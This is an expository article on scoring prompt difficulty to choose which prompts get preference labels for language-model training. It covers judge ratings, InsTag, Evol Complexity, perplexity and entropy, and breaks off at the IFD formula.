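# Scoring prompt difficulty to choose preference data for language models

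## What a prompt difficulty score is and where it is used

A prompt difficulty score is a number that estimates how demanding a request to a language model is. Developers use such scores mostly to decide where to spend money on training data. A language model first learns to continue text, then learns to follow instructions from prompts that each come with one target response, a stage called instruction tuning. Many developers then train it on preference data, which consists of prompts with two responses each and a judgment of which response is better. Prompts are plentiful and nearly free, but judgments cost money, so a developer with a million prompts and a budget for twenty thousand judgments has to select which prompts to have judged, and a difficulty score is one way to do that.

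Choosing preference data well saves more when humans do the judging than when an AI model does. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a judgment by a frontier AI model at under a cent. Data vendors also schedule experts in mathematics or code weeks ahead, and teams often cannot postpone.

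Scoring prompts costs far less than human labeling. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to rate 200,000 prompts at an estimated cost of about $500, or a quarter of a cent each. Human labels for the whole pool would cost at least $200,000. The savings are much smaller with AI labels, because skipping a judgment saves less than a cent, while rating each prompt costs a quarter of a cent at those 2024 prices.

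### From prompt pool to trained model

The developer starts with a prompt pool, a set of unlabeled prompts to choose from. A scorer gives each prompt a number, and a selection rule uses the numbers to make a shortlist, such as the top tenth or every prompt above a threshold. Some rules also spread the shortlist evenly across topics.

The policy, the model being trained, then generates several responses to each shortlisted prompt. Lambert describes it as a working assumption of the field that responses should come from the policy itself or a closely related model, because models differ in their writing patterns. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead drew responses from 30 open-weight models to get a wider range of content and quality.

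Then people or a model compare the responses. Human labelers typically see two responses and rate their preference on a multi-point scale, which developers usually reduce to better or worse before training. A model often scores each response separately, and the developer then pairs them. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled five responses per prompt, scored them automatically, and took the best as "chosen" and the worst as "rejected". A prompt with one chosen and one rejected response is a preference pair. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one. Both responses may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the policy can still learn from the pair.

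Some pipelines don't score prompts at all. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent family of models from Japan, describes a preference dataset whose prompts the team drew mostly at random from its instruction-tuning data. The team then used a judge model's scores to choose which responses to pair. Since a team today may well choose prompts at random, random selection is the baseline a prompt scorer has to beat.

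What happens to the finished pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into a scale:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(reward gap)

The reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this gap into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

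In the older way of training, developers fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, by adjusting it until the judgments they collected come out as probable as possible under this formula. They then use reinforcement learning to push the policy toward high-scoring responses without letting it drift far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on the pairs directly, with this loss for each pair:

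Loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, c is the chosen response, r is the rejected response, and π is the probability that the policy gives a response. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move from that model. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. The expression inside σ serves as the reward gap, and the literature calls it the implicit reward gap.

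Both formulas contain only differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, which Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. The loss has no separate term for how badly the policy does on a prompt overall, so this can matter only through the pairs that the prompt yields. For the same reason, comparisons within a prompt do not fix the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's, so ranking prompts by average reward relies on differences in level that the labels do not determine.

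The gap also determines how much each pair affects the policy's update, because the gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by σ(−gap). Relative to the frozen model, the weight is one half when the policy favors neither response, close to zero when it strongly favors the chosen response, and close to one when it strongly favors the rejected response.

### Four things called difficulty

Papers on data selection use "difficulty" to mean at least four different quantities, and treating evidence about one as evidence about another causes a good deal of confusion.

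Judged complexity is how demanding a prompt looks to a language model that reads it, regardless of what the policy can do. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate the prompts in five public DPO datasets on a scale from very easy to very hard. Most were rated medium or hard. Djuhera and colleagues take this as a sign that challenging prompts produce stronger alignment, but the ratings alone cannot show this because they do not compare training on hard prompts with training on easy ones. Other ratings combine complexity with related qualities. Li and colleagues used a score that counts how many of seven properties a prompt has, including complexity (several components or levels of depth), specificity, domain knowledge and relevance to the real world.

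Measured difficulty is how badly a given policy does on a prompt, which a developer measures by sampling responses and scoring them. Xiao and colleagues define it as the mean reward of N sampled responses, with a lower mean indicating a harder prompt. They chose ten samples because these gave nearly the same distribution of means as twenty. The method needs no human labels, but it does require running the policy ten times per prompt and having a reliable reward model. Because the score depends on the policy as well as the prompt, it goes out of date when the policy is trained further.

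Pair difficulty is how hard it is to tell the chosen response from the rejected one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) measures it by the implicit reward gap under a model already trained on preferences, with a smaller gap meaning a harder pair. The same prompt can yield both easy and hard pairs, depending on which responses the policy generates.

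The value of a label is how much including it in the training data improves the finished model, which nobody can observe beforehand. That value also depends on how the label is used. Melikidze and colleagues built datasets from the same prompts with different rules for choosing which two responses to compare, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each with direct preference optimization (DPO). Choosing the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain raised the average over four benchmarks by 0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random pairs raised it by 0.046, and the two rules that selected for a large predicted gap in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. For training a reward model, the uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones. A fifth rule, which always paired a large Qwen model's response with a tiny one's, did best for DPO (0.137) and worst for reward models.

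Hard pairs were therefore poor choices to label for DPO in that experiment. Qi and colleagues report nearly the opposite, with DPO on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps matching or beating DPO on the full set. They filtered pairs that already had labels, whereas Melikidze and colleagues chose which responses to send for labeling. Still, the disagreement is reason enough not to assume that difficult pairs are valuable.

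Some invented prompts show how much the four can differ. The first is long and routine: "Put these forty references into one citation style, sort them by surname, number them, and drop any published before 1990." A judge that counts steps and constraints will rate it as complex. A capable policy gets it right nearly every time, so its measured difficulty is low. If two sampled responses are both correct, a label comparing them has almost no value. If one is missing an entry, the pair is easy to judge in principle, though a labeler may need ten minutes to notice the omission.

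The Phaistos Disc is a Bronze Age clay disc from Crete, inscribed in a script that nobody can read. A judge without this information may well rate the prompt "Translate the inscription on the Phaistos Disc" as easy, because it looks like an ordinary one-line translation request. A policy that invents a translation every time fails every time, so the measured difficulty is as high as it can be. Two invented translations are nearly impossible to rank, so a preference label on them is noise. But if one sample in ten admits that the script is undeciphered, pairing it with an invented translation makes a pair that is easy to rank and probably valuable, because it rewards the policy for admitting ignorance.

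Any judge would rate the prompt "Suggest a name for my bakery" as simple, and the policy answers it well, but the preference pair is hard to label because two pleasant names differ only by taste. Whether the label is worth paying for depends on whether the developer wants the model to learn that particular labeler's taste.

### What each score needs as input

A difficulty score can save money on labeling only if a developer can compute it before the labels exist. Some scores need only the prompt, such as ratings by a language model and the outputs of complexity scorers, which are models trained to produce such ratings more cheaply. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, can also be computed from the prompt alone.

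A predicted failure rate estimates how often the policy will answer a prompt badly. The predictor needs only the prompt at scoring time, but it first has to be trained on the policy's past results. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems rather than preference data, trains BERT, an older type of language model, to predict difficulty from the rewards and perplexities produced during the policy's own training.

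Other methods need the policy's responses to the prompt being scored. Xiao and colleagues use the mean reward of those responses. The method tested in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) ranks prompts by entropy, a measure of the policy's uncertainty, and then picks the response pairs with the largest absolute reward gap. Computing an absolute gap doesn't require a label for which response is chosen. The signed gap that Qi and colleagues use does require one, so it can't save any labeling, though it can still cut the cost of training.

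| Score | Input at the moment of scoring | Can it run before anyone pays for labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by a language model | Prompt alone | Yes |
| Trained complexity scorer | Prompt alone | Yes |
| Perplexity of the prompt | Prompt alone | Yes |
| Predicted failure rate | Prompt alone, with a predictor trained on the policy's earlier results | Yes |
| Perplexity of a response; instruction-following difficulty | Prompt with a reference response | Yes, if a reference response exists |
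| Mean reward of samples | Sampled responses and a reward model | Yes, at the cost of sampling |
| Entropy with unsigned reward gap | Sampled responses | Yes, at the cost of sampling |
| Signed reward gap | Labeled pair | No |

Readers are most likely to misread the row on reference responses. Much of the work on difficulty comes from instruction tuning, where, as Qi and colleagues note, methods typically use perplexity or loss to measure how hard it is to generate a specific response. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt, is a score of this kind. Papers often present these scores as properties of the prompt, although they also depend on the response. This does no harm in an instruction-tuning dataset, where every prompt already has a target response and nobody has to write one to compute the score. A prompt pool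 has no target responses. A developer can have a model write them, but the score then reflects that model's answer as much as the prompt.

### The benchmarks behind the comparisons

Studies of prompt selection mostly judge their success on a handful of public tests:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, and a language model grades the answers.
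- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and reports a win rate, the share of responses that a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers to those of a fixed GPT-4 Turbo baseline.
- Arena-Hard, from Li and colleagues, has 500 prompts out of real user chats, and a judge model compares each response with a strong baseline's.
- WildBench, from Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, has 1,024 tasks from real users, and a judge model works through a checklist written for each task.
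- RewardBench tests reward models instead of policies: it reports how often the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, in four parts (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Some newer work uses its successor, RewardBench 2.

AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, because its judge is biased toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. Telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but with length control the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%.

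The prompts in two of these benchmarks were selected with the same kind of score that the benchmarks help to evaluate. Li and colleagues discarded every prompt with fewer than six of their seven qualities, and Lin and colleagues dropped every task that three language models all rated easy or very easy. AlpacaEval had no such filter, and Lin and colleagues criticize it for including questions such as what the capital of Australia is. Lin and colleagues also count coding and debugging as over 57% of Arena-Hard, while coding is 6% of AlpacaEval. A developer who selects training prompts by judged complexity may end up with data more like Arena-Hard than AlpacaEval, and a gain on Arena-Hard alone could come from that resemblance.

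## Complexity scores from language-model judges and trained scorers

The most direct way to estimate a prompt's difficulty is to ask a language model. These scorers read only the prompt and differ mainly in what the model outputs: a number on a scale, a list of tags, a node count or a verdict on usefulness.

### Rating on a scale

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared several complexity scores for choosing instruction-tuning data and published the wording they used. For direct rating, they gave ChatGPT (the 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo) one question at a time and asked it to score the question's "difficulty and complexity" from 1 to 10, without giving reasons. This single score covers two different qualities, and the prompt includes no guidance on how to weigh them. A task can be complex without being difficult, such as formatting forty references,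 or difficult without being complex, such as translating the Phaistos Disc.

Other teams word the scale differently. Djuhera and colleagues took their verbal labels from Magpie, a framework that comes with annotation prompts. In *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the scale runs from 1, for an instruction that is easy to answer, to 10, for one that is challenging for ChatGPT.

Direct ratings bunch together, which is their main practical problem. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" and 8, 7 and 8 to three more elaborate versions of it. It gave a request to rate a restaurant a 4 and all three elaborations an 8. Developers use the scores to make a shortlist, so if half the pool scores 8 and nothing scores higher, taking the top tenth amounts to drawing at random from the 8s.

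### Counting tags and nodes

*#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measures a prompt's complexity with a count instead of a rating. ChatGPT lists the intentions behind the prompt as short tags, each with a brief explanation, and the number of tags is the complexity score. The prompt "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy" gets three tags: food recommendation, quantity and health.

ChatGPT had no fixed list of tags to choose from, so the raw output was messy. Across 17 instruction-tuning datasets it came to more than 100,000 different tags, many of them variants of one another. Lu and colleagues cleaned them up in four steps:

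1. They dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
2. They removed capitals and special characters and reduced words to their stems, so that "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve" became one tag. This left 7,157.
3. They merged tags with nearly the same meaning, such as "information request" and "request for information", by clustering numerical representations of the tags. This left 6,587.
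4. They merged tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

The last clean-up step keeps many math prompts from getting two points for one intention. The frequency cutoff can make a score too low, because a prompt with a rare demand can lose the tag for it.

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 check a sample of the results, and it found every tag correct in 96.1% of cases. The check covered wrong tags but not missing ones, which lower the count. They suggest that missing tags are one reason small differences in average tag count did not reliably predict a trained model's performance.

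InsTagger, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 773,000 tagged examples to avoid calling ChatGPT for every prompt. On 1,000 held-out examples, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and spurious tags, was 31.8% when tags had to match exactly and 73.4% when close paraphrases also counted. The second figure is more relevant here because the number of tags does not depend on their wording.

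Every tag counts the same, so "quantity" adds as much to the breakfast prompt's score as a tag for a mathematical proof would add to another prompt's. Conversations also collect tags from every user message. Lu and colleagues' data pool averaged 4.48 tags per example, and the 6,000 examples they selected from it averaged 16.56. They went through the examples from most tags to fewest, taking an example only if it added a tag not yet covered in that pass. They began each new pass with an empty list of tags. This prevents near-copies of one complicated request from dominating the selection.

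Another method counts the nodes of a semantic tree, a diagram that breaks a request into concepts and shows which depend on which. For "Suggest a name for my bakery", a plausible tree has four nodes, with "suggest" at the root, then "name", "bakery" and "my", each below the one before. Asking for a short French name adds two more. Liu and colleagues, who took the idea from Yingxiu Zhao and others, told ChatGPT to turn the instruction into a tree and return only the number of nodes. Because ChatGPT never wrote the tree down, nobody could check the count against it, and the count may be little more than another direct rating on a scale with no upper limit.

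### Judging whether a prompt is useful

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger judge, Llama 3.1 405B, on prompts for preference training. They tried a binary verdict (useful or not useful) and a scale from 0 to 5. For each, they sampled five judgments per prompt, averaged them and dropped the prompts below a cutoff. Averaging reduces bunching because five binary verdicts can give six different averages, and five scores from 0 to 5 can give 26. It also reduces the random variation in the judge's answers, by a factor of about 2.2 if the five errors are independent, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

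A bigger problem is that such judges often rate something other than difficulty. Yu and colleagues say theirs measures prompt quality. In a separate check, they had GPT-4 and the same Llama model rate prompts from 1 (pretty useful) to 5 (harmful). The published wording defines a useful prompt as one that clearly asks a question, is concise and specific, and relates directly to its topic or follows given instructions. "Suggest a name for my bakery" is useful by that standard, though it is easy. Favoring concise prompts also works against complexity, because most ways of making a prompt more demanding make it longer.

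Usefulness and complexity judges can also disagree about junk prompts. In a set of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Yu and colleagues found a cluster of 804 written as film scripts with no instruction. A usefulness judge should reject these, but a complexity judge might rank them high because they are full of characters, settings and dialogue. Usefulness judges make mistakes too. When the team read the ratings from its separate check, it found that both models sometimes gave a poor prompt a 2 or a 3.

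Djuhera and colleagues have their judge label difficulty and input quality separately, so the two aren't mixed up. The judge rates input quality from very poor to excellent, giving low marks to prompts that lack context or leave the user's intent unclear. In four of their five preference datasets, the judge rated more than three quarters of the prompts good or excellent. In the fifth, HelpSteer, it rated 35% average or worse.

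### How the Evol Complexity scorer works

Liu and colleagues built Evol Complexity to get finer distinctions than direct rating gives. It is one of the scorers behind DEITA, their family of instruction-tuned models. They made sets of prompts that become harder step by step, had ChatGPT score the prompts in each set side by side, and trained a small model to predict the scores.

The process began with 2,000 random prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that an OpenAI model generated. ChatGPT made each prompt harder over five successive rewrites, which gave six versions of each prompt, including the original. The rewriting instructions come from the earlier WizardLM project and use four operations: adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, and requiring more steps of reasoning. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, and people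 must still be able to understand and answer the result.

Suppose the seed is "Write a packing list for a weekend trip." Its versions might develop as follows (the prompt and all the scores are invented).

| Round | Operation | Change to the prompt | Rated alone (1–10) | Scored together (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "Write a packing list for a weekend trip." | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Add a constraint | Adds "Everything has to fit in a 20-litre backpack and weigh less than six kilograms in total." | 7 | 2 |
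| 2 | Make it specific | Replaces "a weekend trip" with "two nights of hiking between unstaffed mountain huts in the Scottish Highlands in late October" | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | Deepen | Adds "For each item, explain what could go wrong on the trip if the hiker left it at home." | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | Require more reasoning | Adds "Estimate each item's weight, add up the total, and drop the least important items until it fits." | 8 | 4 |
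| 5 | Add a constraint | Adds "The hiker has a nut allergy, owns no stove, and can spend at most £60 on new gear." | 8 | 5 |

For the last column, ChatGPT receives all six versions in a single prompt, ranks them and scores each from 1 to 5. It may also give a 6 to a question too complex for it to answer. If no version gets a 6, at least two must have the same score.

Scoring the versions together separates them because ChatGPT can compare them directly. When it rates the round 3 version alone, it can only use a general standard for an 8, which the round 4 version fits equally well. The two versions share a topic and most of their words, so the extra demand stands out when they are side by side. The instruction to rank also discourages equal scores. In Liu and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT rated the restaurant prompts 4, 8, 8 and 8 one at a time, but 2, 3, 4 and 5 together. The birthday prompts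 went from 8, 8, 7 and 8 to 1, 2, 4 and 6.

In the final step, Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA-1 7B, a small open model, to predict the score from the prompt. The training set had up to 12,000 examples, from six versions of each of 2,000 seeds. Like a direct rater, the trained scorer takes one prompt at a time, without information about which prompts came from the same seed. It can still tell similar prompts apart because its training labels distinguish them. The score of a conversation with several turns is the sum of the scores of its turns, so ten trivial turns at 1 point each outscore any single prompt.

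Scores that spread prompts out can still rank them in the wrong order. One rewrite of a birthday-message prompt changes "dogs, cats, birds, or reptiles" to "canines, felines, avians, or cold-blooded creatures" but otherwise asks for much the same message. Its joint score is 4, while the plainer version's is 2. Direct rating put the rewrite one point below the plainer version. A model that can write one of these messages can surely write the other, so the near-equal direct ratings seem more accurate for this pair. A scorer trained on joint scores like these may learn to reward ornate wording.

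Scores from different seeds also lack a firm common scale. ChatGPT compares each version with other versions of the same seed, so the easiest version of a hard problem could get a 1, and so could a request for a birthday wish. Reward models have a similar problem, but it is milder here because ChatGPT uses a scale as well as ranking the versions. For example, the restaurant seed started at 2 and the birthday seed at 1. Alpaca's prompts are also mostly simple, so the seeds start at roughly similar levels. The scores would be less trustworthy if the seeds mixed small talk with olympiad problems.

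### Variants for code and medicine

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, adapted the procedure to programming and left out the ranking. They had ChatGPT rewrite prompts from Code-Alpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions, for four rounds, and labeled each prompt with its round number, from 0 for the original to 4 for the last rewrite. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label from the prompt. They too scored a conversation by adding up the scores of its turns.

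Using the round as the label avoids the ranking calls and guarantees five evenly spaced labels per seed. But the labels are accurate only if every rewrite succeeds and every round adds the same amount of difficulty. If ChatGPT turns "Reverse a string" into "Reverse a string in Python and print the result", the label rises by one point even though the task has hardly changed. A judge that saw both versions could give them the same score.

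Wang and colleagues used the scorer twice. They first cut 2.5 million examples to a pool that combined the 200,000 with the highest complexity scores, the 200,000 longest, and three datasets from academic papers. Removing duplicates left 336,000. They then ranked these examples by a weighted sum of complexity and quality, skipping those that added little variety. They measured quality by how many automatically generated tests each example's code passed. A developer choosing prompts for preference labeling could use only the complexity term, because measuring quality this way requires a response.

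For medicine, Zhang and colleagues used direct ratings from gpt-3.5-turbo. Average scores for their source datasets ranged from 4.54 for MedQuad, a set of short medical questions, to 8.8 for a synthetic set they built from Wikipedia's biomedical concepts. Filtering cut MedQuad from 47,000 instructions to 6,000, and MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, from 183,000 to 59,000. For their synthetic data, they also had a model rewrite the instructions in two steps to make them harder. The original questions from MedQA, another exam set, averaged 7.35, and the rewritten set averaged 8.07. This rise is small for prompts deliberately made harder, which fits the tendency of direct ratings to cluster around 8.

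To choose prompts for preference labeling, Zhang and colleagues took the highest-rated instructions from each dataset, about 100,000 in all. They then collected responses from eight models and had GPT-4 score and rank the responses. Choosing within each dataset mattered because a single ranking of the whole pool would have favored the Wikipedia set and left little room for the short questions in MedQuad.

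### What the scores cost

The methods differ in how many model calls they need and in whether that number grows with the pool.

| Scorer | Work before scoring begins | Work for each prompt in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | None | One call to a judge, which returns a number |
| Semantic tree | None | One call to a judge, which returns a number |
| InsTag with ChatGPT | None | One call, which returns tags and explanations |
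| InsTagger | Tagging about 773,000 examples and training a 7B model | One run of the 7B model, which writes out the tags |
| Usefulness judge | None | Five samples from a 405B model |
| Evol Complexity | About 12,000 ChatGPT calls and training a 7B model | One run of the 7B model, which returns a number |
| Code variant | Four rewriting calls per seed and training an 8B model | One run of the 8B model, which returns a number |

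Liu and colleagues considered direct rating and node counting too expensive to run on their full pools of about 300,000 and 100,000 examples, so they tried both methods on 50,000 examples from each pool. Evol Complexity takes about 10,000 ChatGPT calls for rewriting and 2,000 for ranking, whatever the pool's size, so it needs fewer calls than direct rating once the pool exceeds about 12,000 prompts. Each ranking call is longer, though, because it contains six prompts. The trained scorer still has to read the whole pool, but it is small. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a 405-billion-parameter judge needs about 58 times as much as a 7-billion-parameter scorer, before counting that the judge repeats each judgment five times.

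The cost of rating prompts matters more when labels are cheap. At GPT-4-Turbo's 2024 cost of a quarter of a cent per prompt, rating a million prompts costs $2,500. That adds little to the cost of 20,000 human judgments, but it is more than twelve times the cost of 20,000 AI judgments. A developer who uses AI labels would therefore do better to use a small trained scorer or choose prompts at random. The cost of rating matters less when generating and ranking responses is expensive. Each medical prompt that Zhang and colleagues selected needed eight responses and a ranking by GPT-4, so one short rating from a cheaper model added little to the total.

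### What the scorers cannot know about the policy

None of these methods takes the policy as an input, so their scores are the same for a weak policy and a strong one and don't change as training improves the policy.

Some of the scores reflect what a model can do, but usually not the model being trained. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, a 10 means that an instruction is hard for ChatGPT, but the policies they trained were versions of Llama 3. In Evol Complexity, a 6 marks questions that ChatGPT in 2023 judged too complex to answer. A scorer trained on those labels keeps that 2023 standard, so much of what it ranks highest may be routine for a policy trained in 2026.

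These scores don't measure how hard a prompt is for a particular policy. The packing list prompt's Evol Complexity score rises as the prompt is rewritten, but the round 4 version may be barely harder than the round 3 version for a policy that estimates and adds weights correctly, while a policy that is bad at arithmetic may start failing at round 4. InsTag would add one tag for the calculation in both cases. A usefulness judge can tell that the request is clear, but not that the policy already answers it perfectly. Node counts can be low even for prompts that no policy can answer, such as the request to translate the Phaistos Disc, which contains only a few concepts.

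These scorers also don't measure how much the policy's responses to a prompt vary, so they can give a high score to a prompt that the policy answers almost the same way every time.

### Use on preference prompts since 2025

Most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues point out, so public evidence about current practice is limited. In the published work from 2025 and 2026 discussed here, researchers use complexity scores on preference prompts to describe data, check another measure, or provide a baseline for a new method. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 medical dataset is a clearer case of using a rating to decide which prompts get labels.

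Djuhera and colleagues labeled the difficulty of every prompt in their five datasets and then assembled a new mixture, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than the best of the five. They name three criteria for it: high-quality instructions, useful task categories, and pairs in which a reward model also scores the chosen response higher. They do not list difficulty as a criterion, despite having labeled it.

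Xiao and colleagues define difficulty by the policy's mean reward and used a judge only to check that definition. They sorted their prompts by mean reward, drew 200 from each quarter of the list, and had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of these 800 prompts from 1 to 10.

Yu and colleagues compared their own filter, which also examines the responses, with a usefulness judge and InsTag on preference prompts. A binary version of the judge kept 4,299 of the 20,000 WildChat prompts, and a 0-to-5 version kept 15,963. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of responses, the 0-to-5 version kept 5,376 of 10,161. The public InsTag tagger gave each WildChat prompt between 1 and 100 tags. They tried minimum counts from two to five tags, training on 10,000 prompts each time, and chose two. Their reported "InsTag-Difficulty" filter therefore removed only prompts with a single tag, so it is a weak test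 of whether highly complex prompts are worth labeling.

Tag counts are also still used outside preference data. *TAG-INSTRUCT* (2025), which presents a method for making instructions more complex, uses them to track complexity over successive rounds of rewriting.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* drew its preference prompts mostly at random but selected data carefully at an earlier stage of training. It trained 16 versions of a model on different combinations of eight candidate datasets and estimated how much each dataset helped or hurt on benchmarks. This method measures the effect of the data on the finished model, which a complexity score can only predict, but it requires a training run for every combination and cannot rank individual prompts.

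## Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

Perplexity scores come from the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. That model can be the policy itself, so these scores, unlike a judge's ratings, can reflect how difficult a text is for the policy. They also need no judge or trained scorer. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes perplexity as a widely used measure of data difficulty, but adds that the field has no accepted definition of data difficulty.

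A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

PPL(text) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 20 means the model did about as well as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

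Developers apply this idea to the prompt, a reference response, and the policy's own responses. A high value means something different for each.

### Perplexity of the prompt

Scoring the prompt takes the least compute, because the model only has to process it once. High perplexity suggests that the model was trained on little similar text and may therefore have difficulty answering. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) uses prompt perplexity as a proxy for how often a prompt occurs in some form in the training data.

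Unfamiliar wording doesn't make a task hard. A model would assign low probability to almost every token in the invented prompt "pls cut cv 2 1 page thx", though the task is easy. "Translate the inscription on the Phaistos Disc" is ordinary English apart from one rare name, but nobody can translate it.

Perplexity also depends on the kind of text. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) compared the perplexity of code in different programming languages and found that Shell scripts had the highest perplexity for all 18 models tested. Selecting high-perplexity prompts from a pool of code would therefore partly select for Shell. The study ranked languages separately for each model because raw perplexities are not comparable across models, so a developer can't reuse a cutoff chosen for another model.

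The evidence that prompt perplexity tracks difficulty is weak. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) had six models answer each math prompt 16 times. Prompts with higher perplexity tended to have lower success rates, but the rank correlations were only −0.17 to −0.23. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), which compared 11 prompts for each test case, found no definitive correlation between perplexity and performance.

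Researchers also disagree about which prompts to select. *SelectLLM* (Parkar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) included a baseline that picks prompts with low perplexity, which it treats as a sign of certainty and fluency. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) treats high perplexity as difficulty and selects training examples that have it. Sun and colleagues' method trains on low-perplexity prompts first and gradually moves to high-perplexity ones.

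### Perplexity of a reference response

When a prompt comes with a reference response, a developer can measure how well the model predicts that response from the prompt. The formula is the same, but the average covers only the response's tokens. A high value suggests that the model would not have generated this response and may have something to learn from it.

A high perplexity can also mean that the reference is one of many good answers. If the reference for "Suggest a name for my bakery" is "The Proving Drawer", any model will give it a tiny probability, because thousands of other names would work just as well. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes this problem with multiple-choice questions shown without their choices. A model asked "Which of the following is true?" is likely to ask for the options, so the perplexity of the correct option is very large and not meaningful. The researchers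 used GPT-5 to filter out such questions.

High perplexity may also mean that the reference answer is wrong. *SynthCoder* (2025), on training models to complete code, treats examples with very low perplexity as material the model has already mastered and notes that those with very high perplexity contain more errors. The team dropped the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest.

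### Entropy of the policy's own responses

Without a reference, a developer can sample responses from the policy and check how probable the policy found them. Averaging over K samples gives an estimate of entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses:

H(x) ≈ −(1/K) · Σ log π(y_k | x)

Here x is the prompt, y_k is the k-th sampled response and π is the probability under the policy. A high value suggests that the policy has high uncertainty over responses to the prompt.

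Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, rank prompts by this quantity to decide which to label. They sum the log-probabilities of a response's tokens rather than averaging them, so length affects the ranking. For example, a 200-token response with an average loss of 0.5 contributes 100, while a 20-token response with an average loss of 2 contributes only 40, even though the model is much less certain about its tokens. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) averages over the tokens of a single response, generated by taking the most probable token at each step.

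A policy can spread its probability widely even when it has learned the task well. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) divides the uncertainty in responses into three parts: one due to the model's quality, one due to the range of answers the task allows, and one due to the many ways of wording the same meaning. A prompt asking for bakery names would score high on the second. Only the first is a weakness that training could fix.

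Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, illustrate this with hypothetical models answering "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. One model gives varied answers that are all acceptable, and another mostly repeats the same nonsense. The second looks more reliable because its entropy is lower. Ilia and Aziz propose instead estimating the probability of an adequate response by having a classifier judge each sample. This is close to measured difficulty, and it requires a classifier that can recognize an adequate response.

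Muldrew and colleagues also say that entropy alone does not capture how well the policy reflects the labeler's preferences. Their combined method, which *Random Is Hard to Beat* later tested, uses entropy to choose prompts and the absolute implicit reward gap to choose pairs. It aims to find pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, because those pairs affect DPO training most.

### How IFD works

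Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD) to fix a problem with the perplexity of reference responses. A response can be hard to predict because of its own wording, whatever the prompt. IFD therefore compares two losses for the same response, one with the prompt and one without it:

IFD = L(A|Q) / L(A)

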